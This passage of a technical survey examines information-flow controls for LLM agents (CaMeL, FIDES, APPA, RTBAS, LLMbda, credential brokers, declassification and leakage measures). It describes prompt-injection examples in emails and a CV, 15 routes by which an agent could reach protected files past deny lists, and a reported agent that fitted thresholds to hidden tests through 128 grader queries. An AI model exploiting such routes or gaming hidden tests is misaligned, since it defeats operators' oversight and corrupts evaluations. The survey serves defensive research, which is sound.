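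*ContractWarden* gives the operator a simpler choice. A person marks each listed file or folder as `allow`, `deny` or `no_egress`. The kernel refuses to open anything marked `deny`. A process may open something marked `no_egress`, but it then loses network access, and so does any process that later receives data from it. A model can suggest the marks, but a person must confirm each one before the task starts. HiStar offered a similar choice with its levels 2 and 3.

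Ready-made rules in other systems mostly let agents read sensitive data. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes BPFence, which comes with four policy templates. Its data-loss template forbids sending data to a chosen destination after a program has read from a sensitive folder, so the agent can still learn what the folder contains.

| System and policy | What the agent may read | What it may do afterwards |
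|---|---|---|
| ActPlane, rules drafted from project files | Hardly ever limited | Mostly a notice; about a third of clauses block or kill |
| Tether, benchmark policy | No Secret data | Limited after reading Sensitive data |
| *ContractWarden* | Nothing marked `deny` | No network after reading `no_egress` data |
| BPFence, data-loss template | Not limited | No sending to the chosen destination |
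| Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe | Not limited | Not limited; both only record |

Refusing the read works well for the grading log and the reference answers, but less well for a credential that a tool needs to use. If the operator kept the deployment token in a file marked Secret, Tether's policy would keep the token out of the agent's context, but it would also stop the deployment tool from reading the token and sending it to the company's outside server.

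## Tracking labels through the language model

Tether and ActPlane can follow data between files and processes because every read and write passes through the kernel. A language model has no comparable point where data flow can be checked. It computes each output token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it, so any part of the input may have affected any part of the output.

The safe rule is therefore to give every output the full context label. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that any analysis requiring zero flow through a model will either be far too cautious or need too much computation.

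Costa and colleagues measured how much this rule reduces task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks to which a tester can add prompt injections. Their policies mostly forbade consequential actions, such as payments, in an untrusted context. With no attacks, an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, now an old model, completed 84% of the tasks without label checks and 42% with them, averaged across the four settings. In banking, completion fell from 99% to 38%.

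### Two models and a fixed plan

The context label stays low if restricted text never enters the context. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed a way to keep it out, often called the dual LLM pattern. The planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, works only from trusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The harness stores tool results in variables and gives the planner only the variables' names, which the planner can pass to a tool or to the quarantined model.

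CaMeL, a 2025 system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, builds on this pattern by having the planner write a complete program before any tool runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) adapts one of CaMeL's examples, in which a user asks an agent to find the sender's address in the latest email and send that person a meeting reminder. An attacker has added text to the email saying that the meeting is off and that the agent should send a cancellation.

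1. The planner reads the user's request and writes a program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends a reminder.
2. The harness runs the program, which fetches the email. The email has the label "untrusted".
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address, which is also untrusted.
4. The sending tool checks that the subject and body are trusted. The planner wrote both before the program fetched the email, so the reminder goes out.

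An ordinary agent in the same test read the email directly and sent the cancellation. The two-model version is still vulnerable to a different attack, in which text in the email makes the quarantined model return the wrong address. The sending tool in this example doesn't check whether the recipient is trusted, so the reminder would go to an address the attacker chose.

According to Girrens and Wang (2026, *SPA*), CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy for these records. These policies can express rules that comparing two labels can't, but someone has to write each policy correctly.

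CaMeL never shows tool results to the planner. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out the disadvantage that the plan can't depend on anything the tools return.

### How FIDES hides and reveals data

FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner keep choosing one step at a time. Let *T* be the context label.

1. When a tool returns a result, the harness checks the label of the result and of each field in it. Parts with labels at or below *T* go into the context. The harness stores every other part in a new variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
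2. The planner can use a variable's name in a tool call. The harness fills in the value just before the call and checks the value's own label against the tool's policy.
3. The planner can ask a quarantined model a question about a variable. The answer goes into another variable, whose label is the join of *T* and the labels of the variables used.
4. The planner can call `inspect` on a variable with label ℓ. The contents enter the context, and *T* becomes *T* ⊔ ℓ.

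Forwarding three emails to a colleague takes only the second step, and summarising them first takes the third as well. Neither raises *T*. But suppose the planner has to create a calendar entry only if one of the emails asks for a meeting. It can't choose its next action until it knows the answer, so it has to inspect something. (It can inspect a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model instead of the email itself.)

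The table shows the share of tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking, and the number of successful attacks in separate runs with injected text. Costa and colleagues removed some attacks that AgentDojo had wrongly counted as successful.

| Planner | Label checks | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | Off | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
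| Ordinary | On | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| Variables only, no `inspect` or quarantined model | On | 48% | 44% | 56% | 35% | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary planner. With OpenAI's o1, also an old model, the advantage was 16 points. Much of the remaining loss in task completion came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. It confused their names and made calls it didn't need, one of which tainted the context. With the checks off, FIDES still completed about 24 points fewer tasks than the ordinary planner, so the variables alone were a serious handicap. Newer models would probably handle them better.

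AgentDojo's attacks are also out of date. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) left the benchmark out of its tests because current leading models resist its attack texts without any defence. The zeros for FIDES are still meaningful, because they come from policy checks that work the same way however persuasive the injected text is. But the zeros depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which fields an attack would use.

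These tests hid only untrusted data, which is a more important limitation for someone worried about ambient environment state. The planner received trusted secrets in full, and the policies controlled only where it could send them. The results therefore don't show how well an agent works when the harness hides secrets from it.

For secrecy, Costa and colleagues prove only explicit secrecy. For trust, Garby and colleagues say that FIDES has the stronger guarantee of noninterference.

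### How many approvals labels can save

Many agents ask the user to approve each consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing FIDES with an unprotected agent is unfair if the unprotected agent would in practice need a person to watch it. They therefore count approvals. If *v*(*t*) is the number of tool calls in task *t* that break the policy, their two measures are

approvals = sum of *v*(*t*) over all completed tasks

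TCR@*k* = share of all tasks completed with *v*(*t*) ≤ *k*

TCR@0 is the share that an agent completes with no help. The researchers also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and the policies, and must justify opening a variable before it does so. These are their AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model:

| Agent | Approvals | Completed with none |
|---|---:|---:|
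| Ordinary, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary with a context label | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

(The last number of approvals is calculated from the published ratio of 2.9 between the first and last rows.)

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, although FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%). Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because it lets the user endorse data instead of actions. If an outsider's email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. Kolluri and colleagues offer no equivalent for secrets, because they think whether a secret may be released depends too much on the situation.

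These figures are based on the assumption that a person would approve every call in a task that ends well. An approval also counts as unnecessary whenever the policy permits the call, which is reasonable if the only danger is an outsider's text. But an approval request also lets the user catch a misunderstanding or a bad decision by the model, and Kolluri and colleagues say that labels can't replace approvals for that purpose.

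### Reading in a separate branch

A harness can let an agent read text in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, instead of hiding the text from the planner. In APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, an agent can start a child branch at any time. The child receives the conversation so far and its label. Whatever the child reads raises only the child's label. When the child finishes, the harness discards its conversation and gives the parent at most a return value.

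The child has to inherit the parent's label because it inherits the parent's text. If a parent that had read the grading log could start a child labelled {}, the child could submit information from the log.

A return value normally carries the child's label, so free text from the child would restrict the parent as much as reading the source would. To avoid this, the parent can fix a narrow format before the child reads anything, such as a ticket number and a severity chosen from a list. The operator can then decide that answers in this format don't need to raise the parent's label. A child that has followed an attacker's instructions can still return a false value that passes the format check. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo actions the child has already taken, such as sending an email.

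APPA also checks calls before they run. Suppose one tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it. A harness that checks only the current context label will allow the call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. APPA first joins the context label with the expected label of the tool's result, and refuses the call if the recipient isn't allowed to receive data with the combined label. Before a read that would raise the context label, the agent has to accept the higher label explicitly or use a branch. When APPA refuses a call, it lists the steps that would make the call acceptable, such as getting a manager's approval for that one call.

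Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 long office tasks, the agents completed 88% to 90% of runs and no attack succeeded. For GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches and to 35% without the lists of remedies. No attacks succeeded in these runs either, so branches and remedies seem to help agents finish their work more than they protect against attacks.

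Two versions of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp runs and let 26% to 35% of attacks succeed. This is weak evidence against FIDES, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote its policies themselves and left out rules that the tasks depended on, such as sending a message exactly once. On a second benchmark, APPA completed 64% to 77% of runs, again with no successful attacks, but did worse than one version of FIDES on tasks involving an agent's memory.

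Used this way, a branch limits what the parent reads to a short answer in a fixed format, but the child, which is the same model, still reads everything.

### Clearing the conversation, with a proof

LLMbda, by Garby and colleagues, is a small programming language for writing agents. It exists mainly so that people can prove things about them. Besides the usual parts of a language, it has three operations on a conversation with a model:

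- `@e` sends the value of *e* to the model and adds both the message and the reply to the conversation.
- `fork e` runs *e* in a copy of the conversation, then restores the original.
- `clear` empties the conversation, and its label drops to that of the decision to clear it.

A program creates a quarantined model by forking the conversation, clearing the copy, and asking its question there. The answer keeps the label of the data in the question, so it raises the label of the original conversation only if the program adds the answer to that conversation. LLMbda can also remove the parts of a record whose labels are too high for the conversation before sending the rest to the model.

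The conversation has a label of its own, and this creates a problem much like Fenton's trick with skipped assignments. Here `ask` sends a message to the model:

```
ask("Remember that x is 0.")
if secret: ask("Now x is 1.")
answer = ask("What is x?")
```

If `secret` is true, the second message gives the conversation a secret label, and the answer inherits it. If `secret` is false, the program skips that message, so the conversation keeps its public label. The program can then publish the answer 0, which reveals that `secret` is false. LLMbda prevents this by stopping the program when a secret condition leads it to change a conversation with a lower label.

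Garby and colleagues prove noninterference for the language. Write *e*₀ ∼ₖ *e*₁ if two programs differ only in parts whose labels do not permit a flow to *k*. The theorem says that

*e*₀ ∼ₖ *e*₁ implies *V*₀ ∼ₖ *V*₁ and *C*₀ ∼ₖ *C*₁

where *V* is the result and *C* is the final conversation, provided that both programs finish. In the example of the meeting reminder, this means that no change to the untrusted email can alter a subject or body that the program labels as trusted. The program may still reveal something by failing to finish, as the three-line example does when LLMbda stops it.

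The theorem excludes some programs that test labels, because the answer to a test can leak information. Suppose a value labelled {eval} may or may not contain a credential. Testing whether the value's full label is at most {eval} gives a different answer in each case, and LLMbda treats that answer as public, so someone with clearance {} could find out whether there is a credential. The theorem therefore covers only programs that never test labels, that use a single label above the lowest one, or that use only two safer kinds of test. One kind stops the program if the label is too high, and the other gives its answer its own label.

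A second assumption is that the model is deterministic, always giving the same reply to the same conversation, so comparing two runs shows what the secret changed. Real models usually choose words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when their secrets are identical. A realistic theorem would have to compare the probabilities of different outputs, which Garby and colleagues leave for later work. They also assume that all data starts inside the program, which rules out a shell that reads outside files. They have run examples but no benchmark, so LLMbda has the least evidence of practical use of these systems, although its guarantee is the strongest.

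### Estimating which inputs mattered

The safe rule counts every message in the context, including those the model did not use. If an agent reads five documents and answers from one, the other four still raise the label. Several methods try to find the inputs that affected the output and ignore the rest.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, do this by removing documents. The model first answers the question using its full set of documents, *C*. For a lower label *L*, let *C*ₗ be the documents with labels at or below *L*. The method then measures how likely the model would have been to give the same answer with only those documents. It accepts *L* if

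*U*(*C*) − *U*(*C*ₗ) ≤ λ

where *U* is a score for how well the documents predict the answer and λ is the permitted loss. Finally, the model answers again from *C*ₗ alone, and the user receives only the second answer.

In a test with 14 documents per question, the method found exactly the right set of labels for 86% of the questions. On news articles, where the best label was harder to determine, Llama-2 7B lowered the label in 57% of the cases where this was possible. In 23% of the cases where it lowered the label, it had overlooked a document that mattered. In 20 agent conversations where the label could be improved, Llama-2 7B lowered it in 17 and the larger Llama-2 70B in 19. Both models are very old, but the larger one was hardly better than the smaller one on the first test, so results may not depend much on the model. The method needs extra model calls, and with many unrelated labels,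 the number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents.

An overlooked document makes the second answer worse, but it can't leak into that answer because the model no longer has it. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore say that mistakes don't affect safety, which is true of explicit flows. But the method chose *L* by looking at an answer based on all the documents, including the restricted ones. Changing a restricted document could therefore change which label the method picks, and so whether a public answer appears at all. This implicit flow rules out noninterference.

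In the agent system *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a screener runs before the model writes anything and marks the parts of the conversation that seem relevant to the next step. The harness joins the labels of those parts, hides every part of the conversation that the resulting label doesn't cover, and lets the model choose a tool call based on what is left. If the tool's policy doesn't permit that label, the user has to approve the call.

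One version of the screener uses a second model to judge which parts are relevant. The other uses a small model's attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output, and was right in 81% of test cases. RTBAS stopped every AgentDojo attack that broke a policy and lost less than 2% of completed tasks. The researchers trained the attention screener on 40 cases from AgentDojo, so it might do worse on other work. They say that a wrong choice can't compromise security, and give the same reason as Siddiqui and colleagues. But the same implicit flow remains, because the screener reads the restricted text when it decides what to hide.

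Geometric information flow, the method of Štorek and colleagues, leaves the whole context in place and estimates how much of it shows in the output. A model turns each word into a list of numbers. The method works out how far the probabilities for the next token would move if the numbers for one passage changed slightly. Let *U* be a random change of variance τ, *Y* the next token, and *M* a matrix that gives the sensitivity of the output in each direction. The estimate in bits is

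*G* = ½ log₂ det(*I* + τ*M*)

If the output is sensitive in only one direction, by an amount *m*, this becomes ½ log₂(1 + τ*m*), which is 1 bit when τ*m* is 3. In one example, an applicant's CV contains an instruction for a hiring agent to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The method attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to that instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

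Štorek and colleagues report that the method found nearly all the harmful flows in three benchmarks. When Qwen 3 8B, a small model, judged the passages the method picked out, the combination was at least as accurate as GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, for less than 1/80 of the cost. Estimates from small models also worked for models up to 200 times larger, so an operator could use the method without access to the main model's internals.

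They also proved, with Lean, that the information in *Y* about *U* is at most *G* plus an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. The proof covers only tiny changes around one prompt. Replacing `leap-day-booking` with the name of another scenario is not a tiny change, so the bound doesn't apply to it. A low estimate is useful evidence that a passage had little influence, but it doesn't guarantee secrecy. The method also doesn't limit what the agent reads.

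### When the planner is the concern

Most of these systems protect a trustworthy planner from untrustworthy data. Kolluri and colleagues state that FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia all assume a trusted planner, and Girrens and Wang exclude alignment failures from their threat model. Trust labels don't prevent the planner itself from misusing what it finds, which is the concern with ambient environment state. As tested, FIDES would show the planner the full grading log in the example container, because the log comes from the operator.

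Suppose the operator uses secrecy labels instead, gives the log {eval}, and lets the submission accept only data without "eval". (A shell makes such labels hard to assign, so suppose too that something like Tether supplies them.)

| System | Can the planner read the log? | What limits its use of the log |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | No | Its program can process the log, but the result has the label {eval} |
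| FIDES | Yes, by calling `inspect` | Anything it writes afterwards has the label {eval} |
| APPA | Yes, if it accepts the higher label | It can then no longer submit |
| RTBAS | Yes, if the screener marks the log as relevant | The user has to approve a submission based on the log |
| Geometric information flow | Yes | Only whatever rule the operator adds |

Only CaMeL keeps the log from the planner whatever the planner does. FIDES could do the same if the operator set a clearance and blocked `inspect` for anything above it. As published, FIDES lets the planner choose when to call `inspect`, which works if the planner acts to avoid being misled but not if it searches for hints.

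RTBAS has a related weakness. It hides the log if the screener marks it as irrelevant to the next step, which is when the agent would have gained least from reading it. If the log would help, a good screener marks it as relevant and the agent reads it. Siddiqui and colleagues' method likewise keeps a document if the answer depends on it. Both methods reduce label creep, but they aren't designed to keep useful information from a model.

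The confidentiality policy in FIDES checks the label of the data being sent but not the label of the decision to send it. A planner that has inspected the log can therefore use the log's contents to choose between two public patches stored as variables. Tether permits the same implicit flow. An operator could prevent this by also requiring the decision to have a label without "eval", but then the planner couldn't submit anything after inspecting the log.

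APPA's assumptions fit this concern best because they treat the model as untrusted. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that even a model under an attacker's full control can't make a release that breaks the label rules unless an authority approves it within limits the operator set in advance. The proof holds whatever the planner's motives are, but it covers only releases, not what the planner learns, and it excludes covert channels. For example, a parent agent that wanted to know about leap days could still send a child agent to read the log and receive the answer as one item from a list, if the operator had decided that such answers need not raise the parent's label.

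### Tasks whose next step depends on hidden data

Hiding data works well when the agent can plan without knowing it. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response, using variables where necessary, would be right whatever the data contains, and data-dependent otherwise. They count 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data-dependent, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its messaging tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once the agent has read the file, it is blocked from using the payment tool.

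In one banking task, the agent has to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed GPT-4o the amounts and dates but hid the descriptions, which were the most informative field. The model classified a transaction as suspicious only because the amount was large, and it changed the password. AgentDojo still counted this as a success, and no policy was broken.

Label checks reduce task completion more in systems that fix the whole plan in advance. In Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, the planner writes one plan per request and never receives a tool result. SPA completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks without label checks and 29% with them. It checks each plan before running it, and most of the plans it rejected passed untrusted tool results to actions requiring trusted data, as many ordinary tasks must. When tasks ran over several requests, the checks reduced completion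 from 62.5% to 35.3%.

Coding is even less suited to a fixed plan. A programmer runs a test, reads the error and decides what to look at next, perhaps dozens of times. This works in the example container as long as the test output has the label {}. But if the only message that explains the fault is in a log labelled {eval}, CaMeL's planner would have to write the repair without seeing it. A planner in FIDES could read the message but could not then submit a repair based on it. An APPA child could read the message, but an answer in a fixed format could give the parent only a line number or a type of error. That may be enough to fix a misspelled variable name, but fixing a fault in how the service counts the days of a leap year would probably require the full message.

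## Letting programs use data that the agent may not read

An agent can often work without seeing certain data, as long as the programs it runs can use them. The deployment tool in the example container needs `DEPLOY_TOKEN`, and the grading program needs the reference answers, but the agent doesn't need to see either. A credential proxy handles passwords well because a server's reply normally doesn't contain the password. The problem is harder when a program's output depends on the protected data and the agent needs that output to continue.

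### A compiler that needs secret files

In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, Roy (2026) describes an agent that edits a program that simulates fluid flow, compiles it, and uses the compiler's error messages to correct its edits. Research groups commonly build such programs by adding their own models of materials and chemical reactions to open-source code. Some of these models are unpublished, and others have licences that forbid passing on the algorithms. The agent must not read the model files, because whatever it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine, but the compiler has to read them to build the program.

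Roy's rule lets the agent have the compiled program, which contains the models' numerical constants, and ordinary error messages, which can quote a line from a protected file. The rule therefore permits a limited release of protected information and isn't meant to ensure noninterference.

Four mechanisms stand between the agent and the files, and none can enforce this rule:

- **The container** restricts the user account and the mounted folders. The agent's shell starts the compiler under the same account in the same container, so the shell can open anything the compiler can.
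- **The sandbox** has rules about paths. A path identifies the file but not the program opening it, so a rule that blocks the agent's commands blocks the compiler too.
- **The harness's permission rules** match the text of commands, as well as paths. They can refuse a command that prints a file, but they have to allow the compiler, which can also print a file in some of its output modes.
- **The instruction file**, which the agent reads at the start of each session, can state the rule exactly but doesn't enforce it.

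Other products have similar gaps. Roy quotes GitHub's documentation, which says that Copilot's setting for excluding files doesn't work in its command-line agent. Cursor's documentation says that its ignore file can't stop the agent's terminal from reading the listed code.

### The 15 routes to a protected file

Roy listed 15 ways in which the contents of a protected file could reach the agent, and worked out which rules would refuse each one:

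| Refused by | Routes | Class |
|---|---:|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 | Direct reads by commands on the deny list |
| Sandbox alone | 7 | Shell commands that open the file without matching a forbidden pattern |
| Permission rules alone | 1 | The harness's built-in file-reading tool |
| Neither | 5 | Permitted programs that read the file for the agent |

The last class consists of a build recipe, an MCP server, a script that the harness runs at fixed points, the version-control program and the compiler. The compiler is the most difficult because it must be allowed to read the files for the build to work.

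The evidence is mostly reasoning. The full table has 60 cells, covering four mechanisms and 15 routes. Four cells come directly from the rules, five come from the vendor's documentation, and 21 are Roy's inferences. The other 30 are the same for every route, because the container and the instruction file don't block any of them. Roy ran only two of the 15 routes, using decoy files, and saw both refused. Nobody else checked the classification. The table is good evidence of what these rules can express, but it doesn't show how often an agent would get past them.

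The history of the deny list shows how hard it is to block reads by naming commands. Roy was protecting one folder and one file throughout, yet in five weeks four revisions took the list from 14 rules to 488, 540, 556 and finally 586. The first three revisions added 118, 13 and 4 new command names. The last added none, but it fixed an omission that had left 15 commands blocked for the folder and allowed for the file. A deny list permits anything its author forgot to block, and few people could find an omission by reading 586 rules.

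The rules also interrupted unrelated work. Over seven weeks, the harness refused 64 commands, 54 of which were chains of several commands. It refused a whole chain if any part was forbidden. Only four of the refusals concerned protected files, and none of those four blocked ordinary work on the files.

### What enforcement would need

Type enforcement, the method SELinux uses, comes closer to Roy's rule because it can distinguish between programs. W. Earl Boebert and Richard Kain proposed it in 1985. It blocks any access that its table of rules doesn't allow, and SELinux can move a process to a new domain (a group of processes with the same permissions) when the process starts a particular program. An administrator could therefore let the compiler's domain read the model files and block the agent's domain from reading them. Roy couldn't do this because it requires control of the host machine's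 kernel. Type enforcement also wouldn't stop the compiler from printing a file's contents for the agent to read.

Labels that pass from a process to the processes it starts, as in ActPlane, have the opposite problem. The compiler inherits the agent's restrictions, so the kernel blocks it from opening the model files and the build fails. The operator can exempt the compiler by name, but the agent can then read the files by running the compiler in a mode that prints its input, which is another case of the confused deputy.

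According to Roy, a system that enforced the rule would need four properties:

1. It checks access when a program opens the file, not when the agent issues the command.
2. A program's permission to read does not pass to other programs that it starts.
3. A process cannot gain the permission just by starting the permitted program. Roy found no system with this property.
4. It limits what the permitted program may give back.

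Rules about opening files can't provide the last property, because the compiler has already opened the file legitimately. Flow labels can at least detect the problem. If the compiler's output carries the label of everything the compiler read, the harness can withhold that output from the agent. But Tether, for example, would treat the agent as having read every model file as soon as the compiler printed a harmless warning. Somebody has to decide which parts of the output may have a lower label.

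### The two costs of a trusted broker

A trusted broker is a program that holds the protected files under a separate user account and builds the agent's code for it. The agent sends only the name of a version of its code. The broker compiles that version with a recipe the agent can't edit, then returns a filtered reply, which is all the agent can read. An ordinary user can set up the broker without changing the kernel or the harness.

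One drawback is that security now depends on the filter, because the compiler's output contains protected material. Another is that the agent may lose the ability to correct its own mistakes. It can't work out what to change from a reply of "failed", while the full error message may contain a protected line. A person also has to maintain the build recipe. Roy therefore recommends a broker when the protected files are stable and separate from the code the agent edits, but not when those files are still under development.

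Running the compiled program creates another difficulty, because the agent could write code that calls a protected model with inputs of its choice and prints the results. The broker could withhold the program or its output, but then the agent couldn't test its work.

### Who may release what, where and how much

The broker's filter performs declassification. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort release policies by what information they release, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. They treat "how much" as a simplified form of "what". The table gives possible answers for Roy's compiler and for a grading program that answers questions during a test:

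| Question | Compiler | Grading program |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The type and line number of an error, without the quoted text | Whether the repair passes |
| Who? | The broker's account | The grading program's account |
| Where? | Only in the broker's reply | Only in the grading program's reply |
| When? | After a build | After a submission |
| How much? | A fixed number of replies | At most 1 bit per reply |

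A policy that covers only one of these questions can fail. Suppose a shop's software is allowed to reveal four digits of a customer's credit card number with each purchase. An attacker who can choose which four could collect all 16 over four purchases, even though each release obeys the limit.

Several designs for agents control more than one aspect of a release. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may propose a value for release, such as a file path, but trusted code must check it and then issue a typed release that records the source, the permitted destination and the code responsible. *Agent libOS* allows each release only once, for one sender, one destination and the exact data approved. *MNC* (2026) uses typed releases for messages between agents, in addition to access control and flow control.

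Free text is harder to check with fixed code. FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, uses a separate model to compare each outgoing message with the protected records. The model returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", because an explanation might reveal a secret. The software that handles the agent's tool calls starts the check, so the agent can't skip it. Across the simulated tests, 0% to 3.3% of the protected items leaked. The proof of confidentiality doesn't cover cases where the checking model wrongly returns "SAFE".

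The checking model also has to detect what an agent leaves out. In one attack, an outsider gives the agent a list of true and false records about a person and asks it to delete the false ones. The remaining entries reveal which records are true, even though the agent writes nothing secret.

### Robust declassification

Even a narrow release can reveal too much if an attacker controls it. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate this with a program like the following:

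```
if requested:
    public = declassify(secret)
```

An attacker who can change `requested` controls whether the program releases anything, and one who can copy other data into `secret` controls what it releases. Declassification is robust if attackers can control neither whether the program releases data nor what it releases.

To state this more precisely, let out(*a*, *s*) be what an attacker sees after launching attack *a* on a system with secret *s*. Leaving aside timing and runs that never finish, the condition is that for any attacks *a* and *b* and any secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂,

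out(*a*, *s*₁) = out(*a*, *s*₂) implies out(*b*, *s*₁) = out(*b*, *s*₂).

If one attack can't distinguish between two secrets, no other attack can either. Doing nothing counts as an attack, so an attacker learns nothing more by interfering.

Many useful programs fail this test. A login check, for instance, releases an answer that depends on a stranger's guess. Myers and colleagues therefore define a weaker condition, qualified robustness, which lets a programmer endorse an untrusted input and give it limited influence on the release. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) points out that without such an exception, enforcing robust declassification requires forbidding endorsement. *The Duality of Information Flow* (2026) keeps the strict rule for a password checker. When untrusted data influence the check, the program behaves as if the declassification had not happened, which prevents an attacker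 from finding the password by repeated guessing.

Costa and colleagues note that FIDES enforces a form of robust declassification if its policy requires a trusted context for consequential tool calls but doesn't check secrecy. Such a policy, like Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages, guards against text from outsiders but not against the agent itself.

To keep information from the agent, the operator should treat the agent as the attacker in the definition. Roy's compiler is not robust because the agent chooses the options that determine what the compiler prints. A broker gives the agent less influence, but the agent's code still affects which errors occur and therefore what the error messages quote. Full robustness would require replies that reveal the same things about the protected files whatever code the agent submits, which would rule out much useful feedback. The operator therefore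 has to accept some influence from the agent and limit how much information the replies release.

### Limiting the type of an answer

FIDES can limit a release by its type. Costa and colleagues order types by how much information they can carry:

Boolean ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

The label also includes the data's type, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer derived from an untrusted email but reject a summary of that email. To enforce the type, the software prevents the quarantined model from producing output of any other type. If the planner inspects only a yes-or-no answer, the email can influence its next choice by at most 1 bit.

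The AgentDojo tests didn't include this restriction because most tasks didn't need it, so the results don't show how well agents work with typed answers.

A type that prevents prompt injection may still leak secrets. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) lets a quarantined agent return integers because an integer can't express an instruction. But an integer of unlimited size can encode any secret. The 40-character token from the earlier example has 64⁴⁰ = 2²⁴⁰ possible values, so one integer between 1 and 2²⁴⁰ can identify it. To protect secrets, the operator has to limit the number of possible answers as well as their type.

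### Counting a release in bits

Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, gives a simple rule for a program that always produces the same output from the same secret. If all the possible secrets are equally likely and the program has *N* possible outputs, it leaks

log₂ *N* bits.

With *M* possible secrets, the chance of guessing the right one on the first try rises from 1/*M* to *N*/*M*. Suppose the example container's `SCENARIO` variable could name any of eight equally likely scenarios:

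| What the agent receives | Possible answers | Bits | Chance of guessing the scenario |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 in 8 |
| One yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 | 1 in 4 |
| One of four groups | 4 | 2 | 1 in 2 |
| The name | 8 | 3 | Certain |

A refusal can also reveal information. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) limits what each message can leak to log₂(|*D*| + 1) bits, where |*D*| is the number of allowed values and the added 1 presumably stands for a rejected message. A question that the system can answer with "yes", "no" or a refusal can therefore reveal up to log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6.

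Small releases add up quickly. Twenty yes-or-no answers can separate 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases if each question halves the remaining cases. Smith points out that other questions are much less efficient. Asking "Is the secret 7?" and then "Is it 12?" tests one value at a time, so 20 such guesses separate only 21 cases. By his measure, one question of either kind leaks 1 bit, so the measure for a single answer doesn't show how fast a series of answers will reveal the secret.

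Averages can also be misleading. Suppose a program holds a random 64-bit secret. In one case out of eight it reveals the whole secret, and otherwise it reveals only that this is not such a case. It leaks about 8.2 bits by the usual average measure. A program that always reveals the last 9 bits leaks more on average but leaves 55 bits unknown every time. The first program is far worse if the secret is a password. Smith's measure, which is based on the chance of guessing the secret correctly, reflects this and gives about 61 bits for the first program.

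The number of bits also does not measure how useful they are. An agent that learns whether the hidden tests concern leap days has received at most 1 bit, but that may be all it needs to get a misleadingly high score.

### Limits for the whole session

A limit on each answer is not enough if the agent can keep asking. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on GLM-5.2 that sent 128 requests to a program grading its work on hidden tests. The agent tried different thresholds for its classifiers and kept the ones that scored best. The classifiers were legitimate, but the agent had fitted their thresholds to the hidden tests, so much of the reported improvement was not genuine.

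Disguising the data differently each time can make the problem worse. In *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ways for small firms to disguise prices and costs in questions to a language model. They used invented firms, so that they knew the true figures, and an attacker who knew the method of disguise and typical figures for each industry. Under one method, the attacker estimated 25.0% of profit margins to within five percentage points after one question, and 59.4% after 16. Each new disguise gave another independent view of the same numbers, much as repeated measurements reduce error. The attacker did 29.4 points worse when the firm reused one disguise. (A random alias for a scenario can safely change with each run, because it doesn't depend on the real name at all.)

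In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) propose counting data when an agent reads it. Processing can't add information about a secret, so an agent can't leak more than it has taken in. For each kind of secret *K*,

leak(*K*) ≤ min(total read, total sent after reading *K*).

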